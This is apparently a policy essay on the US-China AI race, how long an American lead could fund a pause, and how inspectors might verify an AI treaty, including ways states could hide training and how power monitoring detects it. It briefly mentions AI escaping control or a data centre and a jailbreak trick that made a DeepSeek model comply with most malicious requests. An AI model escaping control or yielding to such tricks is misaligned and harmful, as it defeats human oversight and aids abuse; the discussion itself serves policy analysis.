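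China's foreign ministry objected within two days, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic is protecting itself from cheap Chinese competitors. Global Times is a state newspaper with its own interests, and the two aims Xiang mentions are compatible, because a longer lead would allow a longer slowdown. But China has little reason to help with a plan whose stated aims include leaving it further behind.

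### The gap in late 2026

By most published estimates, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier 12 to 14. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* gives the same estimate for 2026. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, says "at least several months".

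These figures are uncertain because both countries have models that the public cannot test. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec warns that unpublished Chinese models could make the true gap smaller or larger than it looks.

The United States is much further ahead in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts its advantage over China at about nine to one. A year earlier, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimated the advantage at ten to one, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years.

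China cannot soon close this gap with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the most advanced lithography machines and cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China might well overcome its chip problem within a few years. It has not done so yet, but its AI models have caught up.

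They have done so partly by getting round American controls. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law did not prevent this because it covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic competes with these developers, and China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless.

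In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The US government did tighten its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November.

If ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years, a lead of two or three months is shorter than expected. Copying probably explains much of the difference. American companies also divide the country's compute among themselves and use many of their chips to serve customers, so no single project gets close to all of it.

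### How long a pause the lead would allow

A country that slows down alone can delay its AI only by the length of its lead before its rival catches up, however it spreads the slowdown out. Suppose American companies are three months ahead and stop work completely while China continues at its usual pace. China catches up after three months. If the American companies work at half speed instead, China catches up after six months, and if they work at three-quarters speed, after a year. In each case, the slowdown delays American AI by three months.

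| Estimate of the American lead | Delay before China draws level | How long half speed could last |
|---|---|---|
| None, if China steals the best model (Aschenbrenner) | None | No time |
| 2–3 months (Asia Society, The Cipher Brief) | 2–3 months | 4–6 months |
| 1–2 years, inferred from compute (Alexander) | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |
| 1–2 years by 2028, if Washington closes the loopholes (Anthropic) | 1–2 years | 2–4 years |

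Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own rule the lead over China in late 2026 would allow only about three months. To get more time, he needs either chip controls that lengthen the lead or China's agreement to slow down too, which is why he asks for both.

The calculation may overstate the danger of a slowdown, because it assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. A developer that learns from American models will probably move more slowly when those models improve more slowly. *America First* makes this argument using researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what went into a recent Moonshot model. If the estimate is about right, American companies could coordinate to slow the whole frontier and still keep their lead. *America First* calls this speculation. Coordination would work best if companies delayed public releases more than internal research, but that would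 do little to address the worry that AI could escape from inside a company.

Parrack has a different reason for thinking that the United States can safely slow down. As AI takes over AI research, the country with nine times the compute can run more automated researchers and more experiments at once. It also has more AI workers to spare for its economy and army. On this view, a few months' lead in research matters less because the country with more chips can make up lost time.

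Parrack considers the possibility that China would pool its compute when the United States could not. If the United States had nine times China's compute and, hypothetically, five American companies split it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. The national advantage would also shrink if export controls failed during the slowdown. The argument therefore gives good reason to keep the chips, but less reason to assume that they are enough to stay ahead.

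*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who fear a slowdown overestimate China's AI capabilities. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead. The comparison fits chips better than AI models, where China is close to the United States.

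All of this concerns a country that slows down alone. If the United States and China both paused and kept to the agreement, the United States would still be ahead when the pause ended. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. He still opposes a unilateral American delay.

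### Safety rules and chip sales

Most of the AI laws that companies have fought in the United States would let AI development continue without a pause. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law mainly required the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. In November 2025 Alexander estimated how much these laws would reduce the American lead in AI.

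Alexander began with two non-profits that already did such tests, whose budgets he put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25–75 billion. The tests would then add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

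He then looked at chip policy. In a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips. That multiple would fall to ten if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about two if Washington also let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion.

Alexander's rule that tenfold compute is worth one to two years makes it possible to express these changes as time.

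| Change | American advantage | Approximate loss of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that cost 2% | From 10 to 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Ten rules that each cost 10% | From 10 to 3.9 times | 5–10 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | From 31 to 10 times | 6–12 months |
| Sales of advanced chips | From 10 to 2 times | 8–17 months |

The smuggling and sales figures cover compute added in one year, so the full effect would take time to appear. Even so, the difference is so large that Alexander's main point would hold even if his guesses were far off. Anyone who opposes light safety rules because of China should worry far more about selling it chips, yet he found that some of the loudest opponents of those rules supported the sales. A month after Alexander wrote, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful data-centre chip, to approved Chinese customers.

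Alexander thinks safety rules might even help the American side. Rules that stop an AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also make it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. By preventing an accident, a small rule might also prevent the much harsher rule that could follow.

Alexander's method works less well for rules that delay developers than for rules that cost them money. If a regulator holds back a finished model for a month, the developer loses hardly any compute but a large part of a lead that lasts only two or three months. The company can usually keep using the model for its own research in the meantime, so the true loss is somewhere between almost nothing and a full month. The estimate also doesn't support a long unilateral pause, which Alexander wasn't defending. He points out that even the campaign group PauseAI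 mainly asks for an international treaty that China would sign.

He expects the closest contest to be over applications, where China could put slightly worse models into factories, drones and weapons more quickly. An American rule requiring every school and hospital to assess its software each year might therefore help China more than a rule for five large AI companies.

### Whether a lead gives one country power over others

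Few technologies have let the first country to develop them rule the others. Alexander gives the example of electricity in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from when GPT-4 was new. Electricity made Thomas Edison rich, but it didn't let the United States rule the world, and every developed country now has it. The same is true of cars and computers.

Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber rather than to nuclear weapons, which a country either had or didn't. The stealth bomber left America's enemies with planes that were only somewhat worse, and a two-year gap in AI would similarly leave a country with somewhat worse AI. He sees an exception if AI became able to improve itself extremely fast. A country six months behind might then find that its rival had fusion power and starships.

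But if AI can take off overnight, Alexander argues, the winner of the race would probably lose control as well, because nobody would have time to test each version of an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night. The race is therefore a weak reason to neglect alignment. Losing the lead for a while is tolerable if AI is an ordinary technology, and in an overnight takeoff, alignment matters more than anything else.

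This argument is a good reply to people who call AI an ordinary technology and still insist on winning at any cost. It is less effective against Aschenbrenner, who expects something in between. Progress that took months or a few years could leave researchers some time to correct an AI and still give the leading country a huge military advantage. Aschenbrenner also takes alignment seriously, and wants the lead partly to allow time for that work.

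Aschenbrenner's argument needs either a long lead or extraordinarily fast progress. If military technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of normal progress, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. Technology would have to advance eighty times faster than usual to turn three months into a 20-year gap. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if it came during the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. That is possible, but neither country could rely on it in advance.

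Armies also take years to absorb new technology, so The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily. Bauschard makes a related objection to Amodei's fear of drones. A country whose models score high on benchmarks still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the crews and move the drones to the battlefield. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the United States leads in large models and software while China leads in AI for physical machines. An American lead in models may therefore give less protection than its defenders assume, and the same lead might be more useful to China than to the United States.

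Hacking is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be made in a factory. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. If a Chinese company had built it first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model. That might have caused enormous damage, but the advantage could have been temporary, since the same ability helps defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

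Domination would also require overcoming the rival's nuclear weapons. The United States deploys about 1,700 nuclear warheads. If it launched them all and China stopped 99%, 17 would still get through. Aschenbrenner imagines that the stronger side would destroy most of its rival's warheads before launch. But its leaders could never test the whole plan beforehand, and one surviving submarine could ruin it, so they would need great confidence in their AI as well as a large lead.

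The American nuclear monopoly, the nearest historical case, did not automatically make other countries obey the United States. As Asia Society notes, it lasted just four years. During that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. A rival nation with superintelligent AI might behave differently, because the United States had few bombs for most of the period and did not want to start another world war.

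The leading country would also have to keep control of the AI it built. Bauschard complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control when he discusses safety, yet treats it as a government's obedient tool when he discusses China. The two fears are compatible, because some future systems might obey and others might not. But any estimate of the chance of Chinese rule has to exclude the cases in which nobody controls the AI.

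### What Chinese dominance would mean

People who warn of Chinese dominance have different outcomes in mind, and the milder ones need a much smaller lead.

In the mildest case, a rival nation gains wide influence over how other countries use AI. In the worse of two futures that Anthropic imagines for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world, and China's government gains influence over the countries that depend on them. Raleigh (2026), in *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, fears that free Chinese models will spread censorship and dependence. China's government also exports surveillance tools that help autocrats stifle dissent.

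Other countries are already coming to depend on Chinese AI even though China is not in the lead, since a model only has to be cheap and good enough. An American pause would affect this less than the price of American models. A customer of a Chinese data centre can lose its service overnight, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep running it and can retrain it to discuss subjects that Beijing censors. Many governments buy surveillance tools because they want them, and would look for another seller if China stopped selling them.

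China's coercion of its neighbours would get worse if it led in AI. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. It has also punished smaller offences with trade restrictions, against Australia in 2020 for requesting an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 and against Lithuania in 2021 for letting Taiwan open an office under its own name. According to Anthropic, China's army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. An advantage in drones and hacking might be enough to win a war over Taiwan even if China could not threaten the American mainland. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, a Chinese victory could also shift the lead in compute from the United States to China, or ruin the factories.

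A long unilateral pause could plausibly make such a war more likely, but so could a growing American lead. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people. Chinese leaders could believe they had one last chance to act if the United States was gaining the commanding advantage that Anthropic recommends.

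To rule the whole world permanently, China would have to gain a decisive advantage, survive or disable every nuclear arsenal, keep control of its AI and then choose to govern everybody else. Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might leave other countries alone. Alexander thinks most of them don't believe in superintelligence, because they seem content to be a year or two behind in models while they work on applications. They could change their minds quickly if they saw the technology succeed elsewhere.

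### How different American dominance would be

The case that Chinese dominance would be far worse starts with the Communist Party's record. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of 40 to 80 million deaths under Mao, whom the party still honours. He also lists the recent detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and censorship, and the removal of limits on Xi's rule. American leaders have also done terrible things, but voters can vote them out, courts can overrule them and newspapers can expose them.

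AI could widen this difference. If automated police replace human ones, as Anthropic fears, a dictator no longer needs people who might refuse an order. An elected government with the same technology would start with rival parties and independent judges who had reason to object, though it is less certain that they would succeed.

Chinese companies also seem less careful about safety. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test, a common trick for getting round safeguards made one DeepSeek model comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to fear a Chinese lead even if China doesn't want to dominate anyone. However, an agreement or a customer could change how companies handle safety much more easily than it could change a political system.

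Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the most radical case that it matters little who controls superintelligence. He supposes that superintelligence stays aligned and produces almost unlimited wealth. He argues that China imprisoned Uyghurs because it feared they would revolt, and that a ruler with such technology would have no such fear because nobody could revolt. Letting people live well would also cost that ruler almost nothing. Alexander wants a ruler decent enough not to hurt people for pleasure, and thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all qualify.

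This argument relies too heavily on fear as the motive for oppression. Governments also restrict people because they think they know how others should live. In 2021, for example, China limited children to about three hours of online games a week, though no one thought young gamers threatened the party's rule. A ruler who no longer feared anyone would have less reason to be cruel, but would also have less reason to listen to people. Even with unlimited wealth, those people would still have lost the right to disagree.

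A more modest version of the case, that people in other countries might prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance, is harder to dismiss. American elections and courts mainly protect people in the United States, and a Brazilian or a Kenyan could not vote out either government. But a free press and opposition parties can restrain American foreign policy, and the United States governed postwar Japan and West Germany gently enough to leave behind independent democracies. People in Chile or Iran, where the United States helped to remove elected governments, have reason to be less confident.

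Aschenbrenner's best argument for democracy is that he doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a system in which people can experiment and correct their mistakes. A permanent Chinese empire would end that, and a permanent American one might too if other countries could no longer refuse its decisions. His argument therefore supports preventing anyone from gaining unchallengeable power, rather than making sure that one's own side gets it first.

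## Whether a rival could cheat on an agreement

A mutual pause would keep the United States ahead of China only as long as both countries complied. Each government would worry that the other was secretly continuing to develop AI. Many critics conclude that an agreement is hopeless without trust.

An AI pact between the United States and China could work without trust, Shlomit Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). The two governments are unlikely to agree about censorship or military AI, but neither gains from an AI that evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. Wagman wants them to agree in advance on warning signs, such as a jump in chip use or a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which steps of development should slow or stop when those signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, so the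 aim would be to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each government is better off complying.

Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The United States and China both belong to it. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of them, so governments have a reason to comply even if they distrust each other. But the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, and an AI agreement would need far better enforcement than that.

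### How good detection has to be

Suppose a government would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if inspectors caught it, and the chance of detection is p. On average it gains (1 − p)G and loses pL, so cheating brings a net loss when p exceeds G/(G + L). Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes this condition from a textbook on verification. The chance of detection must exceed 50% if G equals L, 90% if G is nine times L, and 99% if G is 99 times L.

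The penalty for cheating (L) is hard to make large when the cheater is a superpower, because other countries can do little to punish it. The most believable penalty is that the other side would restart its own AI development, which hurts the cheater only if it valued the pause. The gain from cheating (G) also depends on what the government believes, because a government that expects to lose control of its own AI would see little to gain by cheating.

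The formula also assumes that the cheater knows p. Inspectors who keep their best methods secret may catch more cheats but deter fewer. The formula leaves out false alarms, which could wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also leaves out timing, and discovering a secret data centre may be useless if the training has already finished.

### What inspectors could look for

A working paper from the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually be used to verify compliance with rules on projects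 that use thousands of chips for months. The human sources are available now, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. A determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers have done much more work on them.

| Way to cheat | What could give it away | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre | Satellite images, power use, informants | Works for large, undisguised sites |
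| Smuggled or undeclared chips | Factory and sales records, guarded gates, chips that report their location | Records and gates could be ready soon; secure location reports need new chips |
| Forbidden training in a declared data centre | Power meters, devices on cables, logs kept by chips | Mostly simulations and early designs |
| Training spread over many small sites | Electricity data, random visits, technicians who talk | Utilities find similar loads, but nobody has tested it against a cheating state |
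| Secret research on better methods | Hiring, publications, interviews, whistleblowers | Available now, with unknown reliability |
| Stolen model | Unusual traffic leaving a data centre, intelligence | Helps the victim more than an inspector abroad |

### Hidden data centres and missing chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because it produces so much heat. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A data centre with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all the smaller ones.

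Those results are for sites that nobody had tried to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. The size matters a lot to a cheater because, at the chip speed Parshall assumes, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about five months with 100,000 H100s and four years with 10,000.

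One suggested hiding place for AI chips is the sea floor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100 chips could in principle run there undetected. But the builders would need fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, which satellites can watch, so detection would be much more likely during construction or maintenance than during operation.

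A hidden site also needs chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. A cheater who somehow had all of those would have ten times as many as the five-month run would need.

New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. Inspectors from both sides could also guard the gates of declared data centres to check that no chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites the monitoring of missile factories under the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. For chips already on the black market, Scher and colleagues suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers to get inside smuggling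 networks. Foreign inspectors would also want their own sources, since the police might ignore chips going to their own government's secret project.

### Forbidden training inside a declared data centre

A rival might cheat most easily in a data center that inspectors already know about. Most proposed pauses would let people keep using existing models, so many chips would keep running, and an operator could secretly switch some of them to training.

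In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training with a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, the chips all compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Answering users' questions produces no such steady rhythm. In simulations, the detection software recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases where no training was taking place.

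They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step had much effect. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but the software still detected 87% of these runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Hiding the rhythm also meant that the cheater needed almost twice as much compute to reach the same result.

By the deterrence formula, an 87% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the prize is less than about 6.7 times the penalty. Monitoring for longer would not help much, because nearly all the runs the test missed had a rhythm it could not detect. The power readings were synthetic, and the estimated burden of hiding a run comes from a tiny language model. A large battery between the chips and the meter might also flatten the signal, unless inspectors placed another meter between the battery and the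 chips.

### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could train a model without a large data centre. Training normally needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and occasionally combine the results over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a cheater could rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each part of the training below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits.

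Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training a model across sites small enough to stay unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty, using ordinary internet connections and taking up to two years. Two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could exceed the draft's limit on training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would take 34 sites and $31 million, and one of 10²⁶ would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The model from the largest run would be only about as good as one trained normally with a fifth of the compute, mainly because small sites lack the memory for very large models. These results are extrapolations, because the biggest real run of this kind used less than 10²⁴ operations.

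Parshall would look for such sites by monitoring demand on the electricity grid. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes, so it would stand out on a household meter and on most business meters. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro searched for cannabis farms that were stealing electricity and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that these farms used 20 to 40 kilowatts each.

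A more careful cheater would hide the chips in businesses that already used at least five times as much power as the chips hidden there. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 suitable businesses. If 131 of them hid chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one by visiting about 5,300 businesses at random over two years. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 sites, so inspectors would have to make about 48,000 visits for the same chance. That is roughly 24,000 visits a year, somewhat fewer than the American workplace-safety agency already makes.

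Parshall's estimate of 131 sites is far lower than Rahman's 4,700. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator, assumed internet connections ten times faster and let the cheater add memory. With only the memory that MIRI's draft allows, Parshall's estimate rises to 298. At Rahman's prices, 298 sites would cost about $240 million, compared with $3.8 billion for 4,700. A government could afford either, but many more companies could afford the lower figure.

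Parshall's method is also better suited to catching a company than a state. It relies on inspectors being able to trust the electricity records, as American officials looking for an American company probably could. If the cheat were China's government, it would control the power companies, the meters and the police. It could also generate electricity off the grid, which Parshall leaves to future work.

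Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would achieve little, because the data is encrypted and a small site needs no more bandwidth than a household. Keeping track of chips and encouraging whistleblowers look more promising, since a scattered project needs more chips and more accomplices than a single data centre. Parshall expects each small site to need a repair technician about once a year. Future chips could show roughly where they are by answering coded messages from computers at known locations, because no reply can travel faster than light. If thousands of chips stopped answering, inspectors would know something was wrong.

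Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, is more pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites his argument that AI is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total and unrealistic control over computing in general. This overstates the control needed as long as the most capable systems require tens of thousands of specialised chips.

### Secret research and stolen models

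Secret research leaves the fewest traces. A small team could use computers that the agreement allows to look for better training methods. If a new method cut the compute needed for a training run tenfold, the cheater could replace a 10,000-chip site, which is usually recognisable in satellite images, with a 1,000-chip site that looks like any other air-conditioned building.

Inspectors would have to watch people instead of buildings. They could ask who had hired the leading researchers and who had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the silence probably meant a bomb project. Clues like this can reveal that secret research exists, but inspectors could learn little from them about how far it has got.

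A country could steal a model instead of training one. If both countries had stopped, the thief could get nothing more advanced than the best model that existed when they stopped, but that would still bring a lagging country up to the frontier and shorten its breakout time. Most of the evidence would be on the victim's side, such as unusual traffic leaving a data centre. Encrypting models so that they run only on approved chips might prevent such thefts, but the chips would need much better security than they have now.

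### Detection that comes too late

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre within a year, with the same chance each month until they find it. If the forbidden training takes five months, they have only a 62% chance of finding it before the training ends. If the other side needs four months to respond, inspectors have to find it in the first month for the response to come in time, and the chance of that is about 17%. An inspection system with a 90% chance of detection within a year could therefore fail to deter cheating.

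A state could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. If it had to build a new data centre first, others would get some warning. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four months. But a country that had kept its chips in working order would not need to build a new data centre. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI list how long a country would need to make chips, build data centres or reach a given level of AI among the open research questions.

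Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the time to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause. The model assumes that one country starts six months behind and that each country's compute doubles every six months, even though neither is training stronger models. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips.

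As the time to respond gets shorter, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. These numbers are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about national interests that nobody can measure. But the example still gives a good reason to limit the production of chips as well as their use, since the growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond.

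### Treaties with and without inspections

The critics' best precedent for cheating is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and used it to expand the work it had promised to end. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

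In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

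Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, yet it took about 15 years for one of them to reveal its purpose to the West. This is discouraging for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project in a closed country. The cheating did not let Moscow dominate anyone, even though the United States had already given up its own biological weapons, and the Soviet Union still collapsed. But a secret superintelligence might be far more useful to a cheater than a secret stock of anthrax.

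The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had much stricter checks. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites. For 13 years, American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where they measured large containers and X-rayed parts of some to check that no banned missiles left the plant. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a factory in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

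One treaty isn't enough to prove that inspections prevent cheating, but the contrast is encouraging for an agreement on large data centres. Inspectors can find these and count what goes in and out, as they can with missile factories. A few dozen chips in a warehouse would be harder to check, much like a laboratory that could be making either vaccines or anthrax.

### How intrusive inspection would have to be

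The more a government could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection has to be, and inspectors usually raise that chance by examining more buildings, records and people. If a secret superintelligence would let China rule the world, an agreement would therefore need very intrusive inspections, which would strengthen the fear of global surveillance.

Parshall's figures suggest that a fall in the computation needed for training would increase the intrusion from inspections more than a larger reward for cheating would. Suppose a cheater divides a training run of 10²⁶ operations among small sites and can hide them even in very large businesses. Inspectors would need about 5,400 visits a year for a 90% chance of finding a site within two years, and about 9,800 for a 99% chance. If the run were ten times smaller, a 90% chance would require about 33,000 visits a year.

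Electricity records have already caused this kind of dispute. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, to help them find cannabis growers, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. A site with 16 H100s uses about seven times that much power, so a search for such sites could ignore almost every home. But once officials had the records, they could lower the cut-off or use the records for another purpose.

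Governments also dislike inspections that could expose their secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it thought visits would reveal military and commercial information without catching determined cheats. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also make a country less secure. Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses but not this security risk, so it probably makes agreement look easier than it would be.

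Privacy-preserving checks might reduce both kinds of intrusion. The power meter is a simple example, because it can detect training without showing what the chips are learning. Baker and colleagues discuss more ambitious methods, which could work roughly like this:

1. The chips, or devices attached to them, record sealed digital fingerprints of their work.
2. The operator declares what the work was.
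3. A small computer that both governments have checked repeats randomly chosen pieces of it.
4. The computer reports only whether the results match, while power meters help to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity.

No inspector would need to see the model or its users' data. If this worked, it would greatly weaken the trade-off inside declared data centres. But repeating the same AI computation can give slightly different results, and a dishonest operator might design false work that passes the test. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to deal with both problems, though engineers have not yet built or tested many of the necessary devices.

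Even perfect devices of this kind would not detect undeclared chips. Inspectors would still need informants, sales records and visits to find those, and many of the people they bothered would have nothing to do with AI. Privacy-preserving checks therefore become less useful as dangerous training stops needing large data centres and moves into smaller sites.

Some of the technology that makes cheating harder could also give new power to whoever controls it. For example, if a chip runs only with a current licence, whoever issues the licences can switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown.

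## Who would run the controls and how their power could be divided

If several parties have to approve a shutdown, somebody must choose the parties, pay their staff and decide how many have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union could not settle these questions for atomic energy in 1946.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American group led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, published a plan for controlling atomic energy. Oppenheimer was the group's main scientific adviser. The group doubted that inspectors alone could prevent bomb-making, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.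 The authority would spread its plants over many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would not gain a great lead.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the scheme to the UN, and Baruch added penalties for violations. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or its friends. For atomic offences, Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Acheson thought this gained nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the vote.

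Soviet leaders expected to lose every vote. The UN commission that considered the plan had 12 members, and Moscow could rely on only one of them, Poland. In March 1947 the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko told the Security Council that the Soviet people could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the new authority. That majority could decide where to build reactors in the Soviet Union and how to run its uranium mines, and without a veto Moscow could not stop it.

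The timetable also favoured the Americans. Foreigners would survey Soviet territory for uranium early on, while the United States kept its bombs (about nine in mid-1946) until the controls worked. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which every country would first promise not to make or use atomic bombs, destroy any it had within three months and punish its own violators. This would have disarmed the United States in return for promises that nobody could check.

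On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. Stalin might have refused any plan, since he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

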